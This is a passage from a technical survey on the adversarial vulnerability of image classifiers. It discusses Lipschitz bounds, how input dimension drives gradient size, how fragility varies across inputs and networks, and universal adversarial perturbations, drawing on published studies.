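The gradient at x describes a single point, while a guarantee has to cover the whole neighbourhood. The local Lipschitz constant supplies the missing information. For a function g, it is the largest value of

||g(a) − g(b)|| / ||a − b||

over all pairs of different inputs a and b in the neighbourhood of x. If g is the margin, L is its local constant and m(x) is greater than Lε, then no permitted change can use up the margin, and the classifier is locally robust at x. The global Lipschitz constant has the same definition, except that a and b can be any two inputs in the domain. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, describes it as a measure of worst-case sensitivity. It is at least as large as every local constant. In the example network, it is 2, but within 0.1 of the input (0.2, 0.8) only the first unit is active,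 and the local constant is √2, or about 1.41.

A classifier's confidence at x does not limit how large L can be. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that for any chosen values of margin, loss and L, there is a classifier and an input with a larger margin, a smaller loss and a larger L. This existence proof does not show how often trained networks behave this way, but it rules out a general guarantee based on the scores at x alone.

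Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in general, as *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) notes, so people often use an upper bound that needs only the weights. This bound is the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is the most its matrix can stretch a vector, and ReLU units never increase the distance between two inputs, so the network cannot stretch a change in its input by more than this product.

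The product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two positive inputs by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer divides the first by 10. Together they leave both inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but their norms are 10 and 1, and the product is 10. Five such pairs in a row also leave the inputs unchanged, but the product rises to 100,000. As Johnson and Rim explain, the product is exact only when the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most, which generally does not happen.

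A designer can keep the bound low by holding every layer's norm at or below 1, but this restricts the network more than robustness requires and limits the functions it can represent. Measured slopes give only a lower bound on the global constant. But in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) compared the simplest upper and lower bounds across many architectures and datasets, and found that the lower bound was very close to the true constant.

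A network with a large global Lipschitz constant is not necessarily steep near real images. The constant covers every possible input, including noise, whereas training controls the function only at the training images and, to some extent, around them. The gap between the global constant and the slope near real images seems to come from training. *Upper and lower bounds for the Lipschitz constant of random neural networks* (2023) compares the global constant with the gradient at one fixed input in ReLU networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. The known lower bounds for both grow as the square root of the input dimension, and in some very wide networks the global constant grows no faster than that.

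*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that a trained network's slope varies drastically with how close an input is to the region that the training images occupy. In *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018), the average slope of an ordinary MNIST network was much larger at images altered by the DeepFool attack than at the originals. With adversarial training, the two averages were almost equal, at 0.143 and 0.141. An ordinary network's function can therefore become steeper as an attacker moves away from the image, so the first-order estimate can make the image look safer than it is.

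### Directions read from one input

Johnson and Rim tested how much of a successful attack depends on directions that can be computed from the original image alone. They start with an identity for ReLU layers. Suppose one layer receives z = (2, −3, −4), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0, 0). Removing everything in z that lies along the direction of its negative part, (0, −3, −4), gives the same result. At a given input, each ReLU layer therefore has the same effect as deleting a single direction, v.

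Making this substitution in every layer and multiplying out lets them write the network as the sum of two affine maps. One is the same for all inputs and leaves out the ReLUs. The other depends on the input and has rank at most the number of ReLU layers. They call this sum the low-rank Householder expansion, after the reflection they use to derive it. To find the input directions that change the second map's output, they pass each layer's v backwards through the weights of that layer and the layers before it. Their convolutional MNIST network had seven ReLU layers after they rewrote its pooling steps in ReLU form, so each image had seven such directions out of 784.

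The network labelled 99.48% of clean test digits correctly. Johnson and Rim attacked it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, using changes of up to 10% of the image's ℓ2 length. The attack succeeded on 28.01% of the digits. When they removed the part of each change that lay along the image's own seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions instead lowered it only to 25.42%.

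The test shows that most of the attacks needed these directions. It doesn't show that the changes consisted mostly of them, because a change that only just crosses the boundary will fail if it loses a small but important part. Johnson and Rim's conclusion that these directions span the subspace in which adversarial changes lie is therefore stronger than the test warrants. About a third of the successful attacks worked without them. Single directions also made poor attacks. Steps along them, up to three times as long as AutoAttack's limit, fooled the network on 7.79% of digits, compared with 1.88% for random directions.

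A random subspace is also the wrong control for testing the explanatory claim. The seven directions depend partly on the image, through v, and partly on the weights, which are the same for all images. Removing the directions computed for a different digit would have shown which part matters. If the success rate had again fallen to about 9%, the important directions would be common to many images, whereas if it had stayed near 25%, they would be local to each image.

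In the second experiment, Johnson and Rim used the expansion for training. They replaced the 40-step gradient search that adversarial training runs on each image with a penalty on the output changes that the expansion predicts. The penalty took about as much computation as 2.8 gradient steps. The table shows the percentage of test digits that each network still labelled correctly under AutoAttack, with the size of the change to the image given relative to the length of the image vector.

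| Relative size | Standard training | Householder penalty | 40-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.16 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 99.02 |
| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 98.10 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 76.03 |

The penalty matches 40-step training only up to a relative size of 0.012. At that size, the undefended network's accuracy is 0.38 percentage points below its clean accuracy, so neither method has much vulnerability to remove. At 0.150, the penalty still helps a great deal, but it trails 40-step training by almost 16 points.

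Johnson and Rim attribute the shortfall to the affine region. They calculate the directions at the clean image, and these directions describe how the network responds to small changes there. As a change grows, it switches more units, and each switch adds a rank-one correction, until the original directions no longer describe the network's response. A 40-step search recalculates the gradient after every step, so it can adjust as it moves from one region to the next.

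Even inside the region, deleting v reproduces a layer's output exactly only at x, and approximately when x changes. In the example with (2, −3, −4), the substitute would let through a small increase in the second value and decrease in the third, in a ratio of 4 to 3, while the real ReLU would block it. Close to the image, the expansion is therefore less accurate than the true gradient. Its directions still mattered at a relative size of 0.1 in the removal test, well beyond the range in which the penalty was as good as a search. All of these results come from MNIST, and Johnson and Rim do not claim they extend to larger images.

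### Why gradients are large in the first place

The margin is small compared with the gradient at almost every image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the number of pixels and the usual way of setting a network's initial weights.

The analysis begins with one neuron connected to d pixels. To keep signals at a steady strength from layer to layer, the usual method draws each weight at random with a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight is about 1/√d in size. In the worst case, changing every pixel by ε shifts the neuron's input by about ε/√d per pixel, or about ε√d in total. The same invisible change per pixel therefore has more effect on a larger image. Going from a 28 by 28 grey image to a 224 by 224 colour image raises d from 784 to 150,528 and increases the effect about 14-fold.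 Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted that the effect would grow in proportion to d, because they did not allow for weights that shrink as inputs are added.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the √d growth also holds at initialisation for deep ReLU networks built from fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. The theorem does not cover networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers.

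To see whether training removes the effect, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to as many as 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Copying pixels adds no information and makes the task no harder, and accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on size. The gradients still grew with √d after training, and vulnerability increased with them. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on size, but removed it only at strengths that also reduced accuracy.

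Another of their experiments supports the first-order estimate itself. Across CIFAR-10 networks trained with many types and strengths of regularisation, the average length of the gradient almost determined how vulnerable a network was to changes of 0.5% of the pixel range. Penalising the gradient at each training image gave the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability as training against a multi-step attack. If sharp bends close to the images caused most of the errors, penalising the gradient at the images themselves should have done worse.

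Bartlett and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with random weights. A large gradient may not make an input vulnerable if the gradient changes direction a short distance away, so they also show that it stays nearly constant. In a linear classifier, a random weight vector w is almost perpendicular to any fixed input x when the dimension d is high. This makes w·x only about ||w|| ||x|| / √d, and dividing by ||w|| gives a distance to the boundary of about ||x|| / √d. They show that, with high probability, a random ReLU network with a fixed number of layers is close enough to linear around x that a single step of about this length, relative to ||x||, changes the sign of its output.

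*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) extends the result to random convolutional networks. Its proof sketch combines bounds on margin, slope and curvature. With high probability, the output at x is at most a constant a, the gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 everywhere in that ball. An attacker who follows it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers a positive output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign changes. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layer widths that do not grow much, and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU itself.

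These theorems show that, for any fixed input, most random networks are vulnerable there. Averaging over any given collection of images then shows that a typical random network is vulnerable at most of them, though not necessarily all. Very deep networks can be exceptions. Bartlett and colleagues prove that if a network has at least d³ layers, and the layers are suitably wide, its output is nearly the same for every input of a given length. Such a network has no adversarial examples because it gives every input the same label, which makes its robustness useless.

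A random network does not classify anything meaningful, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linearity. The best recent evidence on trained networks comes from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They trained 192 networks on photographs of seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated images, with each picture scaled to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel enough to fool it on 90% of the images it classified correctly.

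Between the smallest and largest sizes, this figure fell about 6-fold on food and more than 20-fold on AI-generated images, even comparing only the most robust network at each size. If the necessary change per pixel were proportional to 1/√d, its square would have fallen 39-fold. For networks without any defence, the fall on the AI-generated images ranged from 8-fold to 132-fold. The direction of the trend agrees with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, but √d is at best a rough guide to how large the fall is.

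One of the architectures also gave a result that the scaling of initial weights cannot explain, which suggests a different cause. This architecture resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to CLIP, an image encoder whose weights the researchers kept fixed. On food pictures, the squared change needed still fell 6.5-fold, even though the encoder's input size never changed.

The usual alternative explanation is geometric. A theorem shows that if the images of each class were spread fairly evenly through a high-dimensional cube, almost all of them would lie close to the boundary of any classifier. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption of even spread by adding many altered copies to the images of each class and fitting a box around them. The volume of the box shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew, so real images are much too bunched together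 for the theorem to apply. With the measured volumes, the theorem's lower limit on the probability of a successful attack was below zero. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes mainly from the data and high-dimensional geometry or from the architecture of the networks.

### A local mechanism with a shared cause

The evidence on slopes supports the explanatory claim's view that the cause lies near x, but counts against its denial of any shared structure. The margin and gradient at x largely determine the distance to the nearest error. But the ratio of margin to gradient is small at almost every image, partly because of the number of pixels and the scale of the weights, which apply to the whole network. If each vulnerable image were a separate local fault, it would be a coincidence that nearly all images have the same fault.

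Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that penalising gradients at training images also reduced vulnerability on test images, but the improvement did not carry over fully. During training, the average gradient fell on the training images and rose on the test images, and the gap was wider for larger images. They suggest that networks may return to the steepness they had at initialisation away from the training images.

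Part of that gap may come from measuring slope with the gradient of the training loss. This gradient shrinks towards zero when a network becomes very confident of the correct label, even if its scores still change steeply with the input, and a network is usually more confident on images it has trained on. The gradient of the margin does not shrink with confidence in this way, so comparing it on training and test images would better test how local the repair is.

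Inputs can also be vulnerable for the same reason but in different directions. The √d argument explains why gradients are long, but the proofs for random networks change each input along its own gradient and do not compare gradients across inputs. They therefore do not show whether a change computed for one image would also fool the network on others.

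## How vulnerability differs from input to input

Almost every image lies close to an ordinary network's decision boundary, but some lie several times closer than others. We would expect such differences if each vulnerable image had its own local fault, because nothing would make the faults equally severe. The size of the differences matters, and so does whether the same images lie closest to the boundary in different networks.

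### Distances around correct and incorrect labels

An attack can overestimate r(x), because it may miss the nearest point on the boundary. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by using a verifier. The verifier checks whether the network is robust out to a trial distance under the ℓ∞ norm, and each check halves the range of possible values until r(x) is known to within 0.001. The paper reports r(x) for a small MNIST network with 95.82% accuracy, using 100 digits that the network labelled correctly, 100 that it labelled wrongly, and several sets of 100 adversarial examples.

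The distances were much larger around the correctly labelled digits. With a faster verifier that gives only a lower bound on r(x), the average bound over ten digits was 0.0227 for correct labels and 0.0056 for wrong ones. For adversarial examples from two attacks that look for the smallest possible change, the averages were 0.0020 and 0.0009.

The last two figures partly reflect how those attacks work. An attack that minimises the change stops just past the boundary, so its output lies close to it. The ordinary misclassified digits are better evidence, because no attack moved them towards the boundary. On a convolutional MNIST network, rejecting every input with a bound below 0.01 removed 75% of the misclassified digits and only 3% of the correct ones.

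The pattern was weaker on a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy. Correctly labelled images still had larger bounds than misclassified ones, but their bounds were almost indistinguishable from those of adversarial examples made with a single gradient-sign step of fixed size. For these larger networks, Liu and colleagues could compute only lower bounds, so some of the variation may come from how tight the bound was at each image. On the small network, the positive bounds ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact distance.

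Among correctly labelled inputs, the distances roughly followed a normal distribution in most of the networks. The inputs therefore do not fall into separate robust and fragile groups, and any line between the two depends on the chosen ε.

### Failure shares across images and classes

The failure share varies widely too. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, rotated each image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to three pixels in each direction. They measured the proportion of each image's variants that the network labelled correctly, which is similar to 1 − p(x), although these changes are too large for the neighbourhoods considered so far. On CIFAR-10, this proportion was below 75% for 42% of test images and below 50% for 20%. One network recognised one bird at every angle tried, but recognised another bird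 in only 49% of its variants.

The weak images tended to be closer to other classes in the network's last hidden layer. Their variants also received a wider mix of labels, so a tester can find weak images with little computation and without knowing the correct label. With 15 variants per image, this method identified most of the images below the 75% threshold.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured how often a network keeps the same label when Gaussian noise is added to an input. A CIFAR-10 network was much more stable on frogs than on airplanes, and a network for clothing pictures was much more stable on sandals than on pullovers. The least stable images tended to have neutral colours and an object that blended into the background, while the most stable tended to have bright colours and strong contrast.

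Han and colleagues then trained a small network to distinguish stable images from unstable ones using only their pixels, and it classified 92% of test images correctly. When they repeated this for images on which the original network was more confident versus less confident, accuracy was only 58%. So an image's appearance carries a lot of information about its stability, at least for the network on which stability was measured.

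Their method also shows how r(x) and p(x) are related. If a linear classifier has two labels and the noise has standard deviation σ at each pixel, then

1 − p(x) = Φ(r(x)/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With σ = 0.1, an input at distance 0.1 fails 16% of the time, one at distance 0.2 fails 2.3% of the time, and one at distance 0.3 fails 0.13% of the time. Tripling the distance reduces the failure share about 120-fold.

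For deep networks, Han and colleagues replace r(x) with the ratio of margin to gradient, adjusted for several labels. The approximation is good for weak noise and gets worse as σ grows. Where it holds, moderate differences in distance are enough to make failure shares very uneven. This helps explain why noise in the PRBench tests hardly ever changed the label of most images but often changed the label of a few.

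### Similar distances, different numbers of attack steps

In *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability*, Nayak, Rawal and colleagues (2022) argue that inputs equally distant from the boundary can differ in vulnerability, so distance alone is not enough to describe it. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with DeepFool and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps while staying inside the neighbourhood. They compared each image's distance with the number of steps needed to change its label, treating images that needed more steps as less vulnerable. Images at similar distances often needed different numbers of steps, and the correlation between the two measures was low.

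The number of steps an attack takes measures how hard the search is, while r(x) determines whether an adversarial example exists within a given ε. Suppose that two images are both 0.3 from the boundary and an attack moves 0.1 at a time. If the gradient leads straight to the boundary at one image and along a curve at the other, the attack may need three steps for the first and nine for the second. Yet both images have adversarial examples if ε = 0.35, and neither does if ε = 0.25, however long the attack runs. A different step size would change both step counts without changing the network or the images.

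The number of search steps matters if an attacker can make only a few queries, but an attacker with a copy of the network can run the search for longer.

The distances in this comparison are also uncertain. Nayak and colleagues estimate each one from the length of a change that an attack found, which is only an upper limit on r(x), so two images with the same estimate may have different true distances. They attribute the varying step counts to curved search paths, which fits the view that the counts reflect the search.

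Their results on classes are better evidence of variation. In an adversarially trained network, PGD reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 64.8% in the least vulnerable class and from 48.3% to 16.4% in the most vulnerable. Of the images it classified correctly before the attack, the network still classified 70% correctly in the first class and 34% in the second, so the difference in clean accuracy does not explain the whole gap in accuracy under attack.

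### What the spread rules out

No single number can describe a network's robustness at every input. Suppose one network has an adversarial distance of 0.02 at every image, while another has 0.005 at half of its images and 0.035 at the rest. Both average 0.02. At ε = 0.01, the first network is robust at every image and the second is robust at half of them. At ε = 0.03, the first is robust at none and the second is still robust at half.

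The spread in r(x) does not show that different images are weak for different reasons. In the linear classifier with w = (3, 4), one input was more than three times as far from the boundary as the other, although both had the same weak direction. In a deep network, the gradient varies as well as the margin, but a shared cause could still produce a wide range of r(x).

### Whether the same inputs stay fragile after retraining

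Retraining can separate the influence of the input from that of the network. Researchers can train several networks that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, and measure r(x) at the same inputs in each. If one network's distances are all about half of another's, the difference belongs to the network as a whole. If the same images have the shortest distances every time, fragility depends on something about those images that every network learns from the data. If the ranking of images by distance changes completely from one network to the next, fragility depends on chance differences between training runs. Real networks may show a mixture of these patterns.

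Paiton and colleagues ran a small version of this test by training MNIST networks with five seeds. For the one digit whose results they show, the distance to the boundary varied less among the five networks than among different digits in a single network. This suggests that the digit matters more than the seed, but results for one digit cannot show whether many digits, ordered by distance, would keep the same order across seeds.

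Even if the order were stable, all the distances could still rise or fall together. That is one possible explanation for a result in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026). Among ten MNIST networks with nearly equal accuracy, the share of inputs certified robust had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 percentage points.

Changing the architecture is a harsher test. Zhong and colleagues compared three architectures and found that, for 60% of CIFAR-10 images, the proportion of correctly labelled variants differed by less than 0.2 between any two of them. The figure was 76% for clothing pictures and 81% for photographs of house numbers. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If two networks each label more than 75% of variants correctly for 58% of CIFAR-10 images, and their results are independent, about a third of the images will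 exceed that threshold in both.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, provide stronger evidence. They called an image attackable if a gradient-sign change smaller than 0.05 altered its label. They trained detectors to recognise attackable images using three networks with different architectures, then tested the detectors on new images and a fourth architecture. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged images that are attackable with the share of attackable images that the detector flags. On CIFAR-100, the detectors scored 0.874, slightly better than the 0.845 obtained using the fourth network's own confidence.

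The detectors' scores also put an upper limit on how many images were attackable on the fourth network but on none of the other three. If a proportion q of images belongs to a group, flagging every image gives an F1 score of 2q/(1 + q), so the best possible threshold must score at least that much. The detectors' best score for these images was 0.006 on CIFAR-10 and 0.018 on CIFAR-100, so they made up at most about 0.3% and 0.9% of the test sets. If half of the images were attackable on each network, independently of the others, they would make up about 6%.

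Different architectures thus share many of their fragile images. Very robust images were harder to predict. On CIFAR-10, the detectors scored 0.435, while the fourth network's own confidence scored 0.501. All these measurements used a one-step attack, but the ranking of images changed little when Raina and Gales used stronger attacks.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) trained networks with the same architecture but different initial weights, attacked them all at the same image and plotted the adversarial examples along two randomly chosen input dimensions. The points were widely scattered, and the paper concluded that each network has its own vulnerable spots. The plot shows that the successful changes differ between networks, but not that the image is fragile in some and robust in others, because an image can be equally close to the decision boundary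 in every network while the nearest boundary point lies in a different direction each time.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each successful change to an image affected the average output of four copies trained with other seeds. A score of 0 means the change had no effect on the copies, and a score of 1 means it affected them as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other class. The researchers call changes with very low scores adversarial bugs, because these changes exploit quirks of one trained network.

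They repeated the test on a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method for finding weights that still work well when shifted slightly. The table shows robust accuracy for both networks and the percentage of successful changes that scored below 0.05.

| ε | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: changes below 0.05 | SAM: robust accuracy | SAM: changes below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
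| 1/255 | 66.5 | 51.4 | 79.1 | 9.2 |
| 3/255 | 3.7 | 32.3 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 5/255 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 8/255 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

At the smallest ε, about half of the successful changes barely affected the copies, so Szegedy and colleagues' idea of local pockets may describe them fairly well. At 8/255, almost every change affected the copies too. SAM removed most of the quirks and raised robust accuracy by 12.6 points at 1/255, but did not improve it at 5/255. The smallest change that exploited patterns shared by the copies averaged 0.013 under the ℓ∞ norm, or about 3/255, in both networks. The quirks seem to bring the boundary closer to some images, but removing them leaves a weakness that networks with other seeds share.

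An image with a low score may still be vulnerable in the copies, because a different small change might fool them. To find out, Crawford and colleagues would have had to attack each copy separately at the same image. A fuller retraining test would do this for hundreds of images and many seeds, then report how closely the rankings of r(x) agree. None of these studies reports that agreement for networks that differ only in their seed.

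### Changing the data

If the same images are fragile across different networks, something in the data may be responsible. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered whole datasets without changing what the pictures showed, then trained and tested new networks on the altered versions. One alteration, saturation, pushed every pixel towards black or white. At saturation level 16, a pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.91 and 0.4 becomes 0.09.

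Adversarial training gave 43.2% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. Saturating the images raised this to 79.7% but lowered clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) from 85.4% to 80.0%. With standard training, saturation hardly changed clean accuracy. Smoothing the edges of MNIST digits made robustness harder to achieve, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same.

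Ding and colleagues give an example in which robustness changes but the difficulty of the task does not. Suppose that an image has 3,072 independent pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that its label depends only on whether the first pixel is above one half. A perfect classifier exists, and an attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 succeeds on only about 6% of images, those whose first pixel is near one half. If the images are rearranged so that the label depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above one half, a perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker succeeds on at least 92% of images because almost every average is very close to one half. Both classifiers have one flat boundary, and the arrangement of the data determines how far the images lie from it.

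Robustness depends on more than the difficulty of the task. When Ding and colleagues replaced clothing pictures with drawings of their edges, standard training's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, but adversarial training's robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

They tested two explanations for the effect of saturation. Pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves an attacker less room, but letting the attack go beyond those limits did not produce the expected change in robustness. Saturation also moves the classes farther apart, and greater separation was associated with greater robustness. But when they adjusted three versions of MNIST to have the same distance between classes, the networks still differed in robustness, withstanding attack on 91.3%, 94.6% and 98.6% of digits. Because they altered the training and test images together, their results don't show how much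 of an image's fragility comes from its own pixels and how much from the training images.

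## Small changes that fool many inputs at once

Altering a whole dataset can make all its images more or less fragile, even if each image needs its own harmful change. A universal perturbation is a single small change that alters the network's labels for most images, so many of them don't need a change of their own. Universal perturbations are the main evidence against the explanatory claim that vulnerable inputs share no structure.

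### Building one change from many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term and a method for finding such changes. The method starts with a set of training images and a change v that is zero at every pixel. It takes the images one at a time. If adding v to an image alters its label, the method moves on. If not, it runs the DeepFool attack to find the smallest further change that pushes the image over the decision boundary, and adds this to v. Whenever v exceeds the permitted size, the method replaces it with the nearest change within the limit. It goes through the set repeatedly until v alters the labels of a chosen proportion of the images.

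A two-dimensional example shows how one change can work for several images. Suppose the boundary near image A is a vertical line one unit to its right, and the boundary near image B is a horizontal line one unit above it. The method first sets v to (1, 0), which moves A to its boundary. B still needs to move up by one, so v becomes (1, 1). This change has length √2 and works for both images, even though their shortest harmful changes are perpendicular. If m images have flat boundaries one unit away in m perpendicular directions, the combined change has length √m.

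Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one change for each network from 10,000 ImageNet training images and tested it on 50,000 validation images. No pixel changed by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale. The change for VGG-F altered the network's labels for 93.7% of the validation images, and the change for GoogLeNet did so for 78.9%. These fooling rates include images the network had already mislabelled, so they do not equal one minus robust accuracy.

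The changes fooled GoogLeNet on 80.8% of the images used to build them, and they worked almost as well on new images. A change built from only 500 images fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so at least half of them had no image among the 500. If each image's vulnerability were unrelated to the others', a change fitted to 500 images should have had little effect on the rest.

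### How much the boundaries have to agree

A large enough change of any kind will fool a network, so the researchers compared the universal change with others of the same size. On a network called CaffeNet, they gave each change an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of an average image. The universal change fooled the network on about 85% of validation images, while random vectors fooled it on 10%.

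They also scaled a change computed for one randomly chosen image to various lengths and added it to the other images. This directly tests the explanatory claim. The change fooled the network far less often than the universal change did at a comparable length. The sum of many single-image changes also did much worse. The shared weakness is therefore hard to find from one image, and adding up the changes for many images is not enough either.

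The size of the universal change shows that the boundaries near different images are related. If they faced in unrelated directions, a fixed change would work no better on any given image than a random vector. To reach the boundary, a random vector must be about √d times as long as the shortest harmful change, where d is the number of pixel values. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that this length is about 20,000 for most ImageNet images, ten times the length of the universal change.

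Even so, the boundaries do not have to align very closely, because a universal change can alter an image's label while being almost perpendicular to the most harmful direction at that image. With about 150,000 pixel values, √d is about 390, so a typical image lies about 50 from the boundary. If the boundary is flat, a change of length 2,000 needs to move the image only 50 units, one fortieth of its length, in the most harmful direction. The angle between the change and that direction can therefore be as large as 88.6 degrees, compared with typically about 89.9 degrees for a random vector.

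To measure the agreement, the researchers computed the shortest harmful change at many images and scaled each one to length 1. Each scaled change is a normal, a vector perpendicular to the boundary at the nearest boundary point. They made the normals the columns of a matrix and calculated its singular values, which show how strongly the normals concentrate along a few directions. For a linear classifier with two labels, only one singular value would be above zero, because all the normals lie along w. For random directions, the singular values decline slowly. CaffeNet's fell quickly, so a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions approximately contains most of the normals.

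A random vector of norm 2,000 from the 100 leading directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of a separate set of images. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If the normals lie entirely within those 100 dimensions and spread evenly among them, such a vector typically moves an image about 2,000/√100 = 200 units towards or away from its boundary, and moves it at least 50 units towards the boundary about 40% of the time. The assumptions are crude, so the close match may be partly luck, but a modest concentration of normals is enough to explain most of the gap between 10% and 38%.

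### Two theorems that start from local models

The follow-up paper, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), proves that universal changes must exist under each of two conditions. Both theorems assume that the adversarial distance is the same at every input and set it to 1 as the unit of length. Let n(x) be the normal at x.

The first theorem assumes that the boundary near each input is flat, so that any change v with |n(x)·v| ≥ 1 alters the label when someone either adds it to x or subtracts it. It also assumes that an m-dimensional subspace S contains nearly all of every normal: the part of n(x) inside S has length at least 1 − ξ, for some small ξ. Let q be the share of inputs that we allow the change to miss. If the flat model holds out to a distance of

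ρ = √(em) / (q(1 − ξ)),

where e is about 2.718, then there is a v no longer than ρ such that, for at least a share 1 − q of inputs,

label(x + v) ≠ label(x) or label(x − v) ≠ label(x).

The proof draws v at random from S. For any one input, v fails with probability at most q, so a random v fails on at most a share q of inputs on average. At least one v must do as well as this average. The required length grows with √m rather than √d, as in the example with perpendicular boundaries.

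For a linear classifier with L labels, the normals span at most L − 1 dimensions, so the theorem guarantees a short universal direction whenever L is much smaller than d. Deep networks fit this account less well. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that their normals usually need more dimensions than there are classes. With m = 1,000, q = 0.2 and ξ = 0, the formula gives a length of about 261 adversarial distances, but the change that fooled CaffeNet was only about 40. The flat model also allows v to work on some inputs only when subtracted, whereas a universal perturbation has to work when added.

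The second theorem therefore allows the boundary to curve. Curvature is positive when the boundary bends around x, so that a sideways movement reaches it sooner than it would reach a flat boundary. Suppose that there is an m-dimensional subspace S in which, at almost every input, all but a share β of directions have curvature of at least κ. In symbols, for such a direction the label changes whenever

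n(x)·(v − n(x)) + κ||v − n(x)||² ≥ 0.

If this model holds out to a distance of

ρ = √(2 ln(2/q) / m) / κ + 1/√κ,

then there is a v no longer than ρ such that label(x + v) ≠ label(x) for at least a share 1 − q − β of inputs.

With κ = 0.01, the region around x that keeps its label fits inside a circle with a radius of 50 adversarial distances. Moving from x perpendicular to the normal reaches this circle after √99, or about 10, adversarial distances in either direction, whereas it would never reach a flat boundary. The sign of v therefore matters less. The first term in the formula allows for a v that tilts slightly away from the nearest boundary point. With m = 100 and q = 0.2, the total length is about 31, compared with 82 for the flat model.

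Each theorem describes the boundary only near individual inputs. The only link between inputs is a shared subspace, which is enough to produce a single change that fools most of them. A local explanation of why x is vulnerable can therefore be correct without ruling out a shared cause. However, the local models must hold quite far from each input, to about 31 times the adversarial distance in the curved example.

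To test the second theorem, the researchers examined a small network, LeNet, trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the boundary's curvature at the point nearest each of 100 images, averaged it and kept the directions with the largest positive values. The boundary also curved towards most of the validation images in those directions. They then drew random vectors from this subspace, one-fifth as long as ordinary noise must be to change the labels of most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85% of validation images, about as many as the 2016 method does with at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels, which favours the curved model over the flat one.

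Paiton and colleagues raise two doubts about the role of curvature. They found that in networks with standard training, the average curvature near natural images tends to be negative, so on average the boundary bends away from the image. They also point out that earlier papers used several curvature formulas without deriving them, and they argue that only their own formula is correct.

Neither doubt overturns the LeNet result. An average over many directions can be negative while a few shared directions curve strongly the other way, and Paiton and colleagues chose their directions separately for each image. An imperfect formula might give the wrong size for the curvature, but the directions found with it still fooled the network on images the researchers had not used. The measurements do rule out the simpler explanation that boundaries generally wrap around the data.

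### The same change on other networks

A universal change might still work only because of an accident of one training run. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed each change for one network and tested it on the other five. The table shows the percentage of validation images whose predicted labels changed.

| Source network | On the source network | Lowest on another network | Highest on another network |
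|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7 | 42.1 | 71.8 |
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 39.9 | 74.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | 39.2 | 46.2 |
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 55.8 | 73.1 |
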